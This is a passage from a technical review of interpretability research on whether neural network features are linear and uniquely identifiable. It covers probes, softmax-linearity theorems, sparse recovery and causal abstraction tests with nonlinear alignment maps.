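| Size of the activation vector | Separate subspace for each position | Separate subspace for each pair of neighbouring symbols | Position stored as magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
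| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

The magnitude-based edits worked at every size, including in large networks that have a separate subspace for each position, so their success doesn't show that a network uses only magnitudes. The evidence for that comes from the two smallest sizes, where both kinds of linear edit failed. Those failures are probably not due to the method for finding subspaces, because it succeeded on networks of the same size that did not receive their own previous outputs as input.

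Csordás and colleagues present this as a nonlinear code, but the activation vector is still a sum. If eₐ is the direction for symbol a and s₁, s₂, … are the sizes for successive positions, then a sequence that starts with a, b, a gives

y = s₁eₐ + s₂e_b + s₃eₐ + …

We could treat "symbol a in position 1" and "symbol a in position 3" as separate features, and the activations would be linear in them. But in this simplified form, their directions are parallel, so the spark condition fails. A sparse autoencoder could find the 30 symbol directions and still miss these features. If a appeared in both positions, the autoencoder would give it the single coefficient s₁ + s₃, and we would have to work out the two positions from that sum.

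This code also makes small errors more serious. If each contribution were half as large as the one before, the ninth would be 1/256 of the first. An autoencoder could then reconstruct the activation vector to within one per cent and still lose the ninth symbol.

It is unclear how much this matters for language models, because the networks were small and the task was artificial. The code also relies on reading the symbols in order, which would not suit a network that needs to look up any item at any time. Csordás and colleagues suspect that similar codes could arise in transformers, but they did not test this.

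A code in which one feature's contribution depends on the others damages uniqueness more than circles or magnitude codes do. A sparse code may still determine each feature's plane in the case of circles, and the shared directions in the case of magnitude codes. If contributions don't add at all, even the strength of a feature can be undetermined, as the rotating disc showed. Most of the counterexamples that Lee and colleagues list, such as circles for days and spirals for numbers, show that features can be curved or need several dimensions, but not whether the contributions of different features add.

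### Why a successful probe is weak evidence

A linear probe can succeed even when the activations are strongly curved. Suppose a network stores a number z between −1 and 1 as y = (sin z, sin 2z). The second entry rises and then falls as z increases from 0 to 1, so the activations follow a bent path. But the weighted sum

(4/3)·sin z − (1/6)·sin 2z

is within 0.03 of z everywhere in that range, so a linear probe would recover z almost perfectly.

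Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, point out that this also happens with random functions. A weighted sum of enough random cosines can approximate almost any smooth function of z, including z itself. A wide enough network can therefore pass the probe test without having learned anything. They contrast this with what they call a linear world model, in which

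y = Wz + μ + ε,

where μ is constant and ε is uncorrelated with z and has a small variance compared with Wz. They propose three tests to distinguish the two cases:

- **Reverse prediction:** predict the activations from z with the best linear map, and measure the share of their variance that it explains. This share is the reverse R². It can't exceed the share of variance that lies in the activations' r largest principal components, where r is the number of independent quantities in z. Dividing by this ceiling makes different networks easier to compare.
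- **Spectral concentration:** check whether the leading principal components are themselves linear functions of z, giving each of them equal weight.
- **Transfer:** train a probe under one set of conditions, such as one visual style, and test it under another.

One simulation turned two random numbers into 256 random cosines and passed these through a small network. When the network was untrained, a probe recovered the two numbers almost perfectly once there were about 100 units, but the reverse R² levelled off at only about 0.2. Training networks with 1,024 units to report the numbers made probes essentially perfect. The reverse R² was 0.78 with ordinary training and 0.99 when training also penalised large weights. With the penalty, two principal components carried 99.6 per cent of the variance, compared with about 25 per cent in the untrained network. The transfer test was less decisive,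 since very wide untrained networks nearly passed it.

They next tested vision networks on SVG-World, a collection of generated scenes with people and animals in two drawing styles. The results below are for DINOv3-B/16, a network trained on images without labels, and for a copy with random weights. The task was to recover 12 position coordinates. The transfer results use averages over image patches, and the others use the network's summary vector for the whole image.

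| Measure | Trained network | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of positions explained by a linear probe | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| Reverse R² | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Reverse R² as a share of its ceiling, in one style | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Average share of the 32 leading components explained by positions | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Correlation of probe predictions with true positions, same style | 0.91 | 0.51 |
| Correlation of probe predictions with true positions, other style | 0.65 | 0.23 |

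A better-tuned probe raised the random network's score in the first row to 0.66. Training added linear structure, but the positions still explained less than a fifth of the variance in the activations. Five other vision transformers also had a higher reverse R² than their random copies. On photographs of faces, two trained networks reached 28 to 36 per cent of their ceiling, compared with 7 to 11 per cent for networks with random weights.

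Better probe scores did not always mean a more linear representation. From the smallest to the largest DINOv3 model, the share of variance that probes explained rose from 0.855 to 0.914, while the reverse R² fell from 0.257 to 0.169. On two standard sets of generated images, training raised the probe scores but lowered the reverse R², partly because the untrained random networks' activations varied in only a few dimensions.

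The Othello study checked for the effect of random features by training a linear probe on an untrained copy of the network. The probe was only 34 to 37 per cent accurate, so the structure seems to come from training. But the probe may have trained badly, because its accuracy was about what random guessing among three states would give and far below the 62 per cent from always choosing the most likely colour.

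A low reverse R² is also hard to interpret because variance that the chosen features don't explain may come from other linear features. This is less of a concern in SVG-World, where scenes vary in only eight respects besides the 12 positions, so much of the unexplained variance may reflect curvature or interactions between objects. A language model probably has thousands of features that nobody has labelled. Suppose its activations were an exact sum of 100 independent features in perpendicular directions, 12 of them labelled, with each unlabelled feature contributing twice as much variance as each labelled one. The reverse R² would be 0.06, half its ceiling, even though the representation was perfectly linear.

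## Whether training makes representations linear

A strong reply to the worry about curvature is that training makes h linear under certain conditions, so we don't always have to assume that it is. If a network uses a softmax to turn its last layer into probabilities, it can predict perfectly only if that layer is linear in whatever determines the logarithms of the true probabilities. The proof is short and essentially correct. It covers only the last layer and requires perfect predictions, and h ends up linear in the latent variables only if the true log-probabilities are too.

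### Equal probabilities give equal log-ratios

A classifier computes a score for each label, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. A language model does the same with the next token (a word or part of a word) as the label. Let h(z) be the activation vector of the last layer, and let the readout matrix U have one row u_c for each label c. The network's probability for label c is then

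q(c | z) = exp(u_c·h(z)) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ·h(z)).

Suppose the true probabilities have the same form, but with the latent variables in place of the activations:

p(c | z) = exp(w_c·z) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ·z).

The vectors w_c are the rows of a matrix W\*, and we call such probabilities log-linear in z. Training minimises the cross-entropy, the average of −log q for the correct label. This equals a constant plus the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between p and q, so a network that can match the true probabilities must do so at the optimum. Dividing the probability of label a by that of label b cancels the denominators, and taking logarithms gives

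(u_a − u_b)·h(z) = (w_a − w_b)·z for every pair of labels.

We can now centre both matrices by subtracting the average row from every row. This changes all the scores for an input by the same amount, so the probabilities stay the same, and the equations combine into

Uh(z) = W\*z.

The right-hand side is linear in z, so the left-hand side must be too. If every direction in the layer affects the probabilities, h itself is linear in z, no matter how nonlinear the map g from latent variables to inputs is.

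For example, suppose z measures warmth from 0 to 1, and the true log-odds of the label "warm" against "cold" are 3z. If the last layer has only one activation, it must be proportional to z. A network that stored z² could get the log-odds right at z = 1, but at z = 0.5 it would give 0.75 instead of 1.5.

With two activations, the network could store (z, z²) and ignore the second entry when it computes the probabilities. Its predictions would be perfect, but a sparse autoencoder splits this same curve into two directions, one of which looks like a detector for mild weather.

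The first of four theorems by Zhou and Klindt allows for this. As before, r is the number of independent linear combinations of the latent variables that affect the labels, which is also the rank of the centred W\*. If the layer has at least r dimensions, then at every optimum

h(z) = Az + ν(z),

where A has rank r and the readout discards ν(z), so Uν(z) = 0. The theorem puts no limit on how curved ν is. A sparse autoencoder trained on the whole activation vector must rebuild ν as well, so researchers who want to rely on the theorem should first project the activations onto the directions that U uses. A language model's vocabulary is much larger than its last layer, so U probably uses every direction to some extent. But training puts little pressure on directions that barely affect the probabilities.

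### What networks with the same predictions share

The same argument applies to two trained networks, without any latent variables. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that if two networks with last layers of the same width give the same probabilities for every input, their last layers differ only by an invertible matrix. They assume that the differences between the rows of each readout matrix span the layer, which requires at least M + 1 labels for a layer with M dimensions. The result covers language models such as GPT-2 and BERT as well as ordinary classifiers.

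They tested it on four sizes of GPT-2, using about 2,000 sentences. For each pair of models, they found the linear maps that best aligned the two sets of activations, then measured how strongly the aligned activations correlated. The last layers agreed much more closely than the three earlier layers they examined. In smaller experiments with images, agreement increased with the amount of data and with the width of the networks, which ranged from 64 to 8,192 units.

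The theorem would help with the uniqueness of sparse features if the activations were already sparse sums. If one network's activations are Dz and another's are BDz, with B invertible, the same sparse codes z fit both, with dictionaries D and BD. But two networks' last layers can also match when neither is linear in z, for example if both store (sin z, sin 2z). The theorem therefore establishes statistical identifiability up to a linear map, not structural identifiability.

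*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) removed the requirements that the layers have the same width and that the readout differences span the layers. Two models with the same next-token probabilities are then guaranteed to match linearly only within the subspace that affects the output. Outside it, one model's activations can be an arbitrary distortion of the other's.

Marconato and colleagues also prove that if a linear property involves only the subspace that affects the output, either all models with the same predictions have it or none do. An example of a linear property is representing a question linearly. Suppose we append "Is the text written in English?" to a passage. The model represents this question linearly if a fixed linear map, plus an offset, takes the activations for the passage alone to the answer-determining part of the activations for the passage and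 question together.

The theorem doesn't say which. That depends on the probabilities, as another of their results shows. The step from "easy" to "easiest" is parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest", within the relevant subspace, exactly when there is a non-zero constant β such that

log [p(easy | s) / p(easiest | s)] = β · log [p(lucky | s) / p(luckiest | s)]

for every preceding text s. Regularities in language could make this roughly true. It is unlikely to be exactly true, because a text that has already used "luckiest" several times makes that word more likely to appear again, without doing the same for "easiest".

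### From shared predictions to true latent variables

To get from agreement between networks to the true latent variables, one needs a model of how the data arise. Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*, place the latent variables on a sphere, with each class scattered around its own centre v_c. In the standard version of this model, the density within a class is proportional to exp(κ v_c·z), where κ measures how tightly the class clusters. If all classes are equally common, Bayes' rule gives

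p(c | z) = exp(κ v_c·z) / Σⱼ exp(κ vⱼ·z).

Log-linearity therefore follows from the shape of the clusters and does not need to be assumed separately. Reizinger and colleagues prove that h is linear when a continuous encoder and a linear classifier together reach the global optimum. If the activation vectors also have length one, h is a rotation or reflection.

Klindt and colleagues combined this theorem with sparse coding. Training first makes the activations a linear mixture of the latent variables, and sparse coding then separates the mixture. Since nobody knows the true latent variables of a real network, they propose judging the result by how interpretable the features are, assuming that a true feature is easier to interpret than a mixture.

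They acknowledge that the first two steps don't fit together, because the theorem requires as many dimensions as latent variables and places those variables on a sphere. They also point out a problem with judging interpretability by asking people to pick the odd one out. In a list of "apple", "orange" and "android", the answer depends on whether the person is thinking of fruit or of operating systems.

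Zhou and Klindt address the gap between the first two steps. They drop the spherical assumption and replace the number of latent variables, N, with the rank r in the condition on the layer's width.

### More latent variables than dimensions

Because r can be much smaller than N, their theorem that h is generically nonlinear in a layer with fewer than r dimensions does not contradict another theorem, that sparse coding can recover more latent variables than the layer has dimensions.

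In the sparse recovery experiment, 16 latent variables affected the probabilities of 64 labels only through eight weighted sums. An eight-dimensional layer can hold all eight sums, so it can match the true probabilities exactly and the linear theorem applies. Eight dimensions would not have been enough for nine independent sums. The task itself has to combine the 16 variables into eight sums, because the theorem requires the network to keep every combination that affects the labels.

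Zhou and Klindt prove by contradiction that no linear encoder is optimal when the layer has fewer than r dimensions. Suppose a linear encoder Az were optimal. With so few dimensions, A must send some directions in the latent space to zero. Moving along those directions doesn't change the probability the network gives each label, while the true probabilities generally do change. At an optimum, no small adjustment of h near any particular z can lower the loss. Zhou and Klindt show that this requires all the rows of U to be equal. But then the network gives all labels equal probability at every z, and a different linear encoder would do better, which contradicts the assumption that Az was optimal.

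A readout from M dimensions can produce only an M-dimensional family of predictions. For each z, the best encoder selects the prediction in this family closest to the true probabilities, and this choice need not vary linearly with z. In their simulations, nonlinear encoders outperformed linear ones in narrow layers whether the latent variables were exponential, Gaussian or uniform on a sphere.

This proof requires latent variables that fill a region with positive volume, but vectors with at most k non-zero entries lie in a collection of k-dimensional subspaces. The proof therefore doesn't show that h must be curved for sparse features, but linearity is no longer guaranteed either. If each feature sometimes occurs alone, the true log-probabilities span r dimensions and the network's log-probabilities span at most M, so the network can't match the true ones and the log-ratio argument doesn't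 apply.

When the layer has at least r dimensions, the theorem on sparse recovery uses the factorization W\* = U\*A\*, where A\* has r rows and N columns. If at most k latent variables are non-zero and A\* satisfies the spark condition, then the learned matrix A satisfies it too, and only one k-sparse z can produce a given value of Az. This holds because A = BA\* for some matrix B of full column rank, so A sends exactly the same vectors to zero as A\* does.

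This determines z if A is known. The labels alone don't determine A, because any B is consistent with them if U changes to match. A sparse autoencoder has to learn the dictionary from the activations, so Hillar and Sommer's requirement for enough combinations of active features applies again. B can also make the problem harder, because it preserves the spark condition but not the restricted isometry property. A small reconstruction error could then cause a large error in the code.

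In the experiment, recovering the latent variables depended heavily on knowing A. With A known, a search for sparse codes recovered all 16 variables almost perfectly, while a linear readout explained only about half their variance, as expected from eight dimensions. When an algorithm also had to learn the dictionary, the average correlation with the true variables was about 0.86 with one variable active at a time, and considerably lower with two or three. One active variable should be the easiest case, because every activation vector is then a multiple of a single column of A.

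The encoder in this experiment was a matrix applied directly to the latent variables, so it could only be linear. The experiment therefore tests sparse recovery, not whether training makes representations linear.

For a language model, the condition on r is hard to meet. Each next-token distribution is a list of every token's log-probability, and after centring, these lists would have to span no more dimensions than the last layer has. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, they could span up to 49,999 dimensions, while a typical layer has 4,096. Marconato and colleagues concede that there may be no width at which a model could express the true distribution exactly. Most of the variation might still lie in a few thousand dimensions, but Zhou and Klindt have no theorem for a rank that is only approximately small.

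### When each unit matches one latent variable

Their remaining theorem gives conditions under which training recovers individual latent variables without any sparse coding. It uses a model in which the label comes first. Given label c, the latent variables are independent and non-negative, and variable i has the density

λᵢ(c) · exp(−λᵢ(c)zᵢ).

The product of the rates λᵢ(c) is the same for every label, and all labels are equally common, so by Bayes' rule the label probabilities are again log-linear, with w_c = −λ(c). The number of units in the layer and r must both equal the number of latent variables. If the activations are non-negative and have a fixed total variance within classes, and training reaches the optimum with the smallest mean squared activation, each unit is a positive multiple of one latent variable.

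The theorem holds because mixing variables takes more energy, measured as total mean square. If z₁ and z₂ are independent exponential variables with mean one, two units that store them separately have a total variance of 2 and a total mean square of 4. If the units instead store (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and z₂, the total variance is still 2, but the total mean square rises to 5. Mixing with opposite signs would avoid this increase, but a unit that stored z₁ − z₂ would sometimes be negative.

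In this experiment Zhou and Klindt did pass the latent variables through a curved function before the network received them. They used five latent variables and 100 classes. The activations were almost perfectly linear in the latent variables in every set-up, but separating the variables was harder. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, made a large difference over a million training steps. The scores below are average correlations between units and their matched latent variables.

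| Weight decay | Runs with a score of at least 0.90 | Median final score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 of 10 | 0.878 |
| 0.003 | 7 of 10 | 0.946 |
| 0.01 | 9 of 10 | 0.993 |
| 0.03 | 10 of 10 | 0.987 |

They then broke the assumptions one at a time, with weight decay at 0.03. Giving the latent variables a correlation of 0.5 within classes lowered the score only to 0.968. When the product of the rates varied strongly between labels, the score fell to 0.662, although a linear map could still recover the latent variables well (0.960). A network can therefore be almost exactly linear while its individual units match the latent variables badly. Adding an offset for each label to the readout raised the score back to 0.962. Flipping the signs of the latent variables at random half the time reduced the score to 0.049.

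This theorem requires one unit for each variable, which excludes superposition. Zhou and Klindt looked for the same effect in real networks by testing whether more interpretable units were more likely to have a close match in another network. This held for all 12 ordered pairs of four vision networks, and more weakly for language models. In recordings from two macaques, the correlations were 0.158 and 0.135, neither statistically significant. Even the positive results are weak evidence about linearity, since simple features might be both easier to interpret and more common across networks whether or not h is linear.

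### Does log-linearity assume the answer?

In the equation Uh(z) = W\*z, the left side is the network's scores and the right side is the true log-probabilities, up to a constant for each input. Training makes the two sides equal, which makes the part of the last layer that the readout uses linear in the true log-probabilities. The log-probabilities are assumed to be linear in z.

The result depends on how the label affects the latent variables. Suppose they are independent Gaussians with mean zero, and the label changes only their variances. The log-ratios are then linear in the squares zᵢ², apart from an offset. The optimal last layer is therefore linear in the squares too, and the sign of zᵢ can't be recovered from it. The same limit applies when an auxiliary variable, here the label, acts on each source through one function T(zᵢ). The exponential model gives zᵢ itself because its function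 is T(zᵢ) = zᵢ.

The theorem would apply again if we called the squares the latent variables. But we can always find latent variables that make it apply, since we could even use the log-probabilities themselves. If we define the latent variables by log-linearity, we therefore learn little from the theorem about elephants or temperature. Log-linearity becomes an empirical claim, which may be false, when we define the latent variables without assuming it.

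The claim is stronger if we also require the latent variables to be sparse. Each active feature must then shift the log-odds between any two tokens in proportion to its strength, whatever other features are active. This is sometimes reasonable. For example, if one feature makes French words more likely and another makes words for colours more likely, their effects add up to make "rouge" especially likely. It is less reasonable for a word like "not", which can reverse the effect of a feature for praise. Adding a separate feature for negated praise would make the effects add correctly, but the network's features would then differ from the ones we started with.

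In Othello, a move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. Its probability therefore depends on several squares jointly and not on a weighted sum of their states. So although the theorem predicts a last layer that is linear in the log-probabilities of moves, it doesn't explain why Nanda and colleagues could read individual squares linearly from the middle of the network.

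However, in the models with clusters on a sphere and with exponential variables, log-linearity follows from how the data arise, and the theorem then explains why a network would undo an arbitrarily curved g. On Klindt and colleagues' second reading, in which features are functions of the input, the true probabilities would still have to be log-linear in those features. Zhou and Klindt consider the largest gap in their account to be whether a true sparse process lies behind the data, which they call "perhaps a philosophical question that no amount of data or theory will settle".

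### Networks near the optimum

Real networks don't match the true probabilities exactly, and a small loss doesn't guarantee small errors in the log-ratios. Suppose a token has a true probability of one in a million and the network assigns it one in 100,000. If the other tokens keep their correct proportions, this adds only about 0.000007 to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, but the log-ratio between this token and any other is wrong by ln 10, about 2.3. Almost every token is rare in any given context, and the proof uses the log-ratios of enough tokens to span the whole layer. Training could therefore leave considerable curvature in directions that mainly affect rare tokens.

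Some tasks have no optimum. If every picture of an elephant has the label "elephant", the true log-odds are infinite, and a softmax network can keep lowering its loss by increasing its weights. Marconato and colleagues acknowledge the same problem for text, because softmax gives every sequence a positive probability but some sequences never occur. They also set aside the possibility that training stops at a local minimum.

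Zhou and Klindt's simulations avoid part of this difficulty. In the experiments on narrow layers and sparse recovery, they trained networks on exact label probabilities, whereas a language model is trained on the one token that came next. With unlimited data the two objectives have the same optimum, but with limited data the probabilities of rare tokens are much harder to learn from observed tokens.

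### The last layer and the middle layers

All these theorems concern the layer just before the readout, but researchers usually train sparse autoencoders on middle layers. Bhalla and colleagues, for example, used autoencoders on layer 19 of a 32-layer model in their study of curved concepts. Lee and colleagues point out that the proofs in two other theoretical accounts of linear representation, by Park and co-authors and by Jiang and co-authors (both 2024), also don't cover earlier layers.

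The proof doesn't extend to earlier layers because the layers in between are nonlinear. If a middle layer stores √z and a later layer squares it, the last layer is linear in z even though the middle one is not. The training loss depends only on the final output, so training can leave the middle layer nonlinear in z in any way that the later layers can undo.

The evidence on where linearity appears doesn't closely match the theorem either. According to Lee and colleagues, probes and edits for sentiment work best in the middle layers and get worse towards the end, while linear information about times and places stops improving about halfway through. If the readout were the main cause of linear features, we would expect them to be clearest in the last layer. Other causes, such as the way transformer layers add their outputs to a running total, probably matter more in the middle layers.

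The GPT-2 comparison by Roeder and colleagues fits the theorem, but it measures agreement between models, not linearity in any set of features. One could connect the two questions by training sparse autoencoders with several random seeds on both the last layer and a middle layer of the same model. If curvature is an important reason why retrained autoencoders disagree, and training has straightened the last layer, the runs should agree more on the last layer than on the middle one, provided the features in the two layers are about equally sparse.

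## Whether causal tests can replace the assumption of linearity

The theorems about training cover only the last layer, and a good probe score is weak evidence that a representation is linear. Perhaps researchers could drop the assumption of linearity and choose among decompositions by their causal effects. If changing one part of the activation vector always alters the output as changing the concept "elephant" should, there is good reason to call that part the elephant feature, whether or not it is a direction.

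### Swapping parts of a network's state

Causal abstraction is a framework for testing whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. Researchers match each variable in the algorithm with a part of the network's state, then check whether changing the variable has the same effect as changing that part.

A common example is the hierarchical equality task. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is yes if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. A natural algorithm first works out whether the left pair matches (L) and whether the right pair matches (R), then answers yes if L and R are equal.

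Suppose the left pair is a circle and a square and the right pair is two stars. L is false and R is true, so the answer is no. If we replace L with its value from a second input, whose left pair matches, the answer becomes yes. To test a network, we run it on both inputs, copy the part that supposedly holds L from the second run into the first, and let the first run finish. This is an interchange intervention, and the network passes if its output is now yes. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps, on inputs kept out of training, for which the network's most probable output matches the algorithm's.

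Researchers can also swap quantities other than the activations of individual neurons. They first apply an alignment map φ, an invertible function that turns the activation vector into a new list of numbers of the same length. They then swap some of the new numbers, apply φ⁻¹ to get back to an activation vector, and run the remaining layers. Distributed alignment search learns φ by gradient descent, so that the network's outputs after swaps match the algorithm's. The original version restricts φ to orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect the activations.

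Swaps can reject solutions that no amount of unlabelled data could exclude, because those solutions fit the distribution of the activations perfectly. Suppose two features have strengths uniform over the unit square, and the network's output is the second strength, so swapping the first should never change the output. The disc map gives a rival code that represents the strengths (0.7, 0.5) as (0.5, 0.7). The map leaves (0.9, 0.5) unchanged, so swapping in the first number from that point turns the rival code into (0.9, 0.7). This point lies outside the disc, so the true strengths are now also (0.9, 0.7). The output has risen from 0.5 to 0.7, so the rival code fails the test.

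The test works here because we fixed the algorithm in advance. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) explains that a valid abstraction stays valid under any invertible change of the network's variables if the interventions change to match. An analyst who rewrote the algorithm in terms of the rival strengths could therefore make the disc map pass the test.

### Any algorithm in any network

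*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a small circuit that shows what can go wrong. The circuit computes L but never uses it, and it computes the final answer, D, directly from all four objects and copies D to the output. We can describe the circuit's state with two new variables, L and "L equals D". The second always equals R, so the circuit seems to store both variables of the natural algorithm.

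It also passes the swap test. In the example above, L and D are both false, so "L equals D" is true. If we set L to true and hold "L equals D" fixed, D must become true too, and the output changes to yes, but only because the swap overwrites the answer. If we write true and false as 1 and −1, "L equals D" is the product of the two stored numbers, so a linear alignment map can't produce this result.

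Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that such alignments nearly always exist. Their theorem makes five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
3. At every layer, each possible output is the clear winner for at least one activation vector.
4. The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one number to spare in each layer.
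5. The network solves the task.

If φ may be any invertible function, every algorithm for the task aligns perfectly with the network. The alignment holds even when several variables are swapped at once, as long as the swapped values come from actual inputs.

The proof constructs φ one layer at a time. We choose φ so that each of the new numbers, taken alone, is different for every input, which is possible because there are only countably many inputs. After a swap, the number for L identifies the input it came from, and a spare number identifies the original input. Together they determine what the algorithm would answer. This combination of numbers normally never occurs without a swap, so we are free to choose where φ⁻¹ sends it. By the third assumption, some activation vector makes the network give the required answer. Since networks are continuous, all the vectors close to it also give that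 answer, which leaves enough unused vectors to give every combination its own.

The map φ is in effect a lookup table of the algorithm's answers, and the network only has to be able to produce each answer. φ may be highly discontinuous, but requiring it to be smooth would not help with a finite set of inputs, because in two or more dimensions a smooth invertible map can send any finite list of distinct points to any other such list of the same length.

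### Alignments with untrained networks

The theorem establishes only that a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues tested whether training could find one. They used a three-layer network with over 99 per cent accuracy on the hierarchical equality task. With linear maps, interchange intervention accuracy for the natural algorithm fell substantially in the third layer, which suggests that the two variables are no longer separately available there. With a nonlinear map made from a ten-layer invertible network, interchange intervention accuracy was close to perfect in every layer. The most complex maps also scored above 80 per cent on networks with random weights.

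For one algorithm, which copies the first object to an intermediate variable and computes the answer from there, accuracy stayed near 50 per cent with every map. The paper suggests that the nonlinear map was too small, because the activations did seem to identify the first object. Geiger and colleagues cite the difficulty of learning the maps as a sign of how contrived they are, but the maps seem to have been difficult to learn only for this algorithm.

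The second task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. The Pythia language models with 160 and 410 million parameters learned the task, but those with 31 and 70 million did not. Nonlinear maps aligned the algorithm with all the models tested. The alignment was perfect at every size when the weights were random, and somewhat worse for the two small models after training.

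These untrained networks violate the theorem's fifth assumption. If we swap nothing, φ and φ⁻¹ cancel and the network gives its usual wrong answers, so it can't satisfy the full definition of causal abstraction. It can still score well when we do swap, because φ⁻¹ can produce the right answer. A high score on swaps is therefore not evidence that the network can do the task.

### How far the comparison with nonlinear ICA goes

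Nonlinear ICA fails in a similar way. Darmois's construction produces independent components even from data that wasn't generated by independent sources, just as the lookup table maps a network onto an algorithm it doesn't run. In both cases, even a demanding criterion rules out almost nothing once any invertible map is allowed.

The impossibility theorem for ICA concerns the distribution of observations that actually occur, whereas the causal theorem concerns how the network responds to activation vectors, most of which never occur without intervention. Interventions may therefore resemble an auxiliary variable, but an auxiliary variable changes the sources independently of the analyst's choice of unmixing function. In a swap test, φ itself determines how each swap changes the activations, so a wrong map is tested with interventions defined by that same map.

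The proofs also differ, since the disc map preserves a density while the lookup table needs a countable set of inputs. Neither theorem implies the other, and each criterion can rule out the counterexample to the other. The disc map fails a swap test for a fixed algorithm, and the lookup table makes every new number determine all the others, so the numbers are far from independent. Requiring both independence and correct swaps would exclude more decompositions than either requirement alone, but no published theorem seems to show that only one would remain.

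### Limiting the complexity of the map

One reply is to accept only simple alignment maps, but Sutter and colleagues object that there is no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow in exchange for accuracy. Researchers never settled the same argument about probes, where a complex probe may learn the task itself instead of revealing what the network represents.

*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) lists three partial safeguards: assigning separate parts of the system to separate variables, penalising maps that hide a causal influence, and intervening on several variables at once. The first and third don't exclude the lookup table, because its numbers for different variables are already separate and it passes when several are swapped together.

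Requiring the maps to be linear excludes that false result but allows others. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) prove that an invertible linear map can pass the test by connecting a direction that distinguishes the inputs to one that changes the output, even though the network itself doesn't connect them. They prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

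Their main example is two-digit addition, where 27 + 64 requires carrying a one and 18 + 11 does not. In a simplified version, let p be 1 if there is a carry and 0 if not, and suppose that the network stores p but never uses it. Suppose also that a second direction s is 0 on ordinary inputs, and that changing it would add 10s to the answer. Choose the new coordinates

c = p and d = s − p, so that s = c + d.

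For 27 + 64, c is 1 and d is −1. Replacing c with its value from 18 + 11 changes it to 0 and leaves d at −1, so s becomes −1 and the answer falls from 91 to 81. The network behaves exactly as it would if it had used p to compute the answer.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues found this pattern in layer 20 of Llama 3.1 8B, using a rotation followed by an invertible linear map of two coordinates. Deleting those two coordinates lowered the model's accuracy at addition only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, while deleting random pairs made no noticeable difference. The two coordinates therefore seem to contribute little to the model's addition, although networks can sometimes compensate for a deleted part. The same kind of map also made the subject's gender appear to control whether Pythia-1B continued with a singular or plural verb, even though gender does not affect verb number in English.

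Such cases may be detectable. In both false alignments, the direction that distinguished the inputs was perpendicular to the one that changed the output. When the researchers aligned the subject's number with the verb's, which the model does connect, the two directions were not perpendicular.

### Requiring the map to work on new inputs

A lookup table gives no output for an input it doesn't contain, so another reply is to require that the alignment generalise. Sutter and colleagues found that their map for the sentence task did badly on test sentences with names absent from training. The maps for untrained networks had passed on new sentences with familiar names, so ordinary held-out data had not exposed this problem.

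Geiger and colleagues think it matters which maps we allow because they want explanations to generalise. If we explain a child's success at the equality task with shapes and faces by saying that she computes L and R, we expect her to succeed with arrows too. A good account of a network should support the same kind of prediction. Geiger and colleagues cite Huang and co-authors (2025), who used variables located with linear maps to help predict how models would behave on altered versions of a task.

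Testing whether an alignment generalises to new sentences is a better standard than simplicity alone, because we want to know whether it does. But this test is unlikely to exclude every false alignment. The directions for a subject's gender and a verb's number probably work for many sentences outside the training set, and a map that combines them should then work for those sentences too. Generalisation is good evidence that an alignment does not rely on memorised answers, but weaker evidence that the network uses the variable we have named.

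### What the next layer can read

Linear maps might also be special because of how networks compute. Each layer begins by multiplying its input by a matrix, so the next layer can use a feature stored along a direction immediately, while other features need further processing. Geiger and colleagues describe linear decodability as a decent heuristic for what a later stage can easily read, and suggest that an algorithm is more likely to generalise if its variables are stored in a form natural to the network.

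However, the first operation in a transformer layer is usually not a matrix. In the GPT-2 design, both the attention step and the feed-forward step first apply layer normalisation:

LN(y) = γ ⊙ (y − μ)/σ + β.

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the entries of y, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and γ and β are learned constants. Subtracting the mean is linear, and the next matrix can absorb γ and β. Dividing by σ is not linear, because σ depends on the whole activation vector.

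Suppose y = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂, where the two directions are perpendicular, have equal length and each have entries that average zero. Apart from a constant factor and offset, a linear readout of the first feature after normalisation gives

z₁/√(z₁² + z₂²).

If z₁ is 1, its normalised value is 1 when z₂ is 0, about 0.71 when z₂ is 1 and about 0.45 when z₂ is 2. The next layer therefore receives different values for the same strength, and if the first feature is active alone, normalisation removes its strength entirely. The effect is smaller when many features are active, because σ then varies less between inputs. Normalisation also divides every feature by the same number, which preserves their signs and relative strengths, so it is a fairly mild obstacle to identifying a direction, though it does make exact strengths hard to recover.

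Normalisation also limits the theorem that training makes the last layer linear. In this design, normalisation comes between the last activation vector and the readout matrix, so the theorem applies to the normalised vector and not to the activation vector itself.

The more serious difficulty is what happens after the matrix. A feed-forward step applies a nonlinear function to the weighted sums and then a second matrix, which is enough to compute many features that aren't stored linearly. In the Othello example, two ReLU units can compute a disc's colour from m (whose disc it is) and t (whose turn it is), each written as 1 or −1:

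mt = ReLU(m + t) + ReLU(−m − t) − 1.

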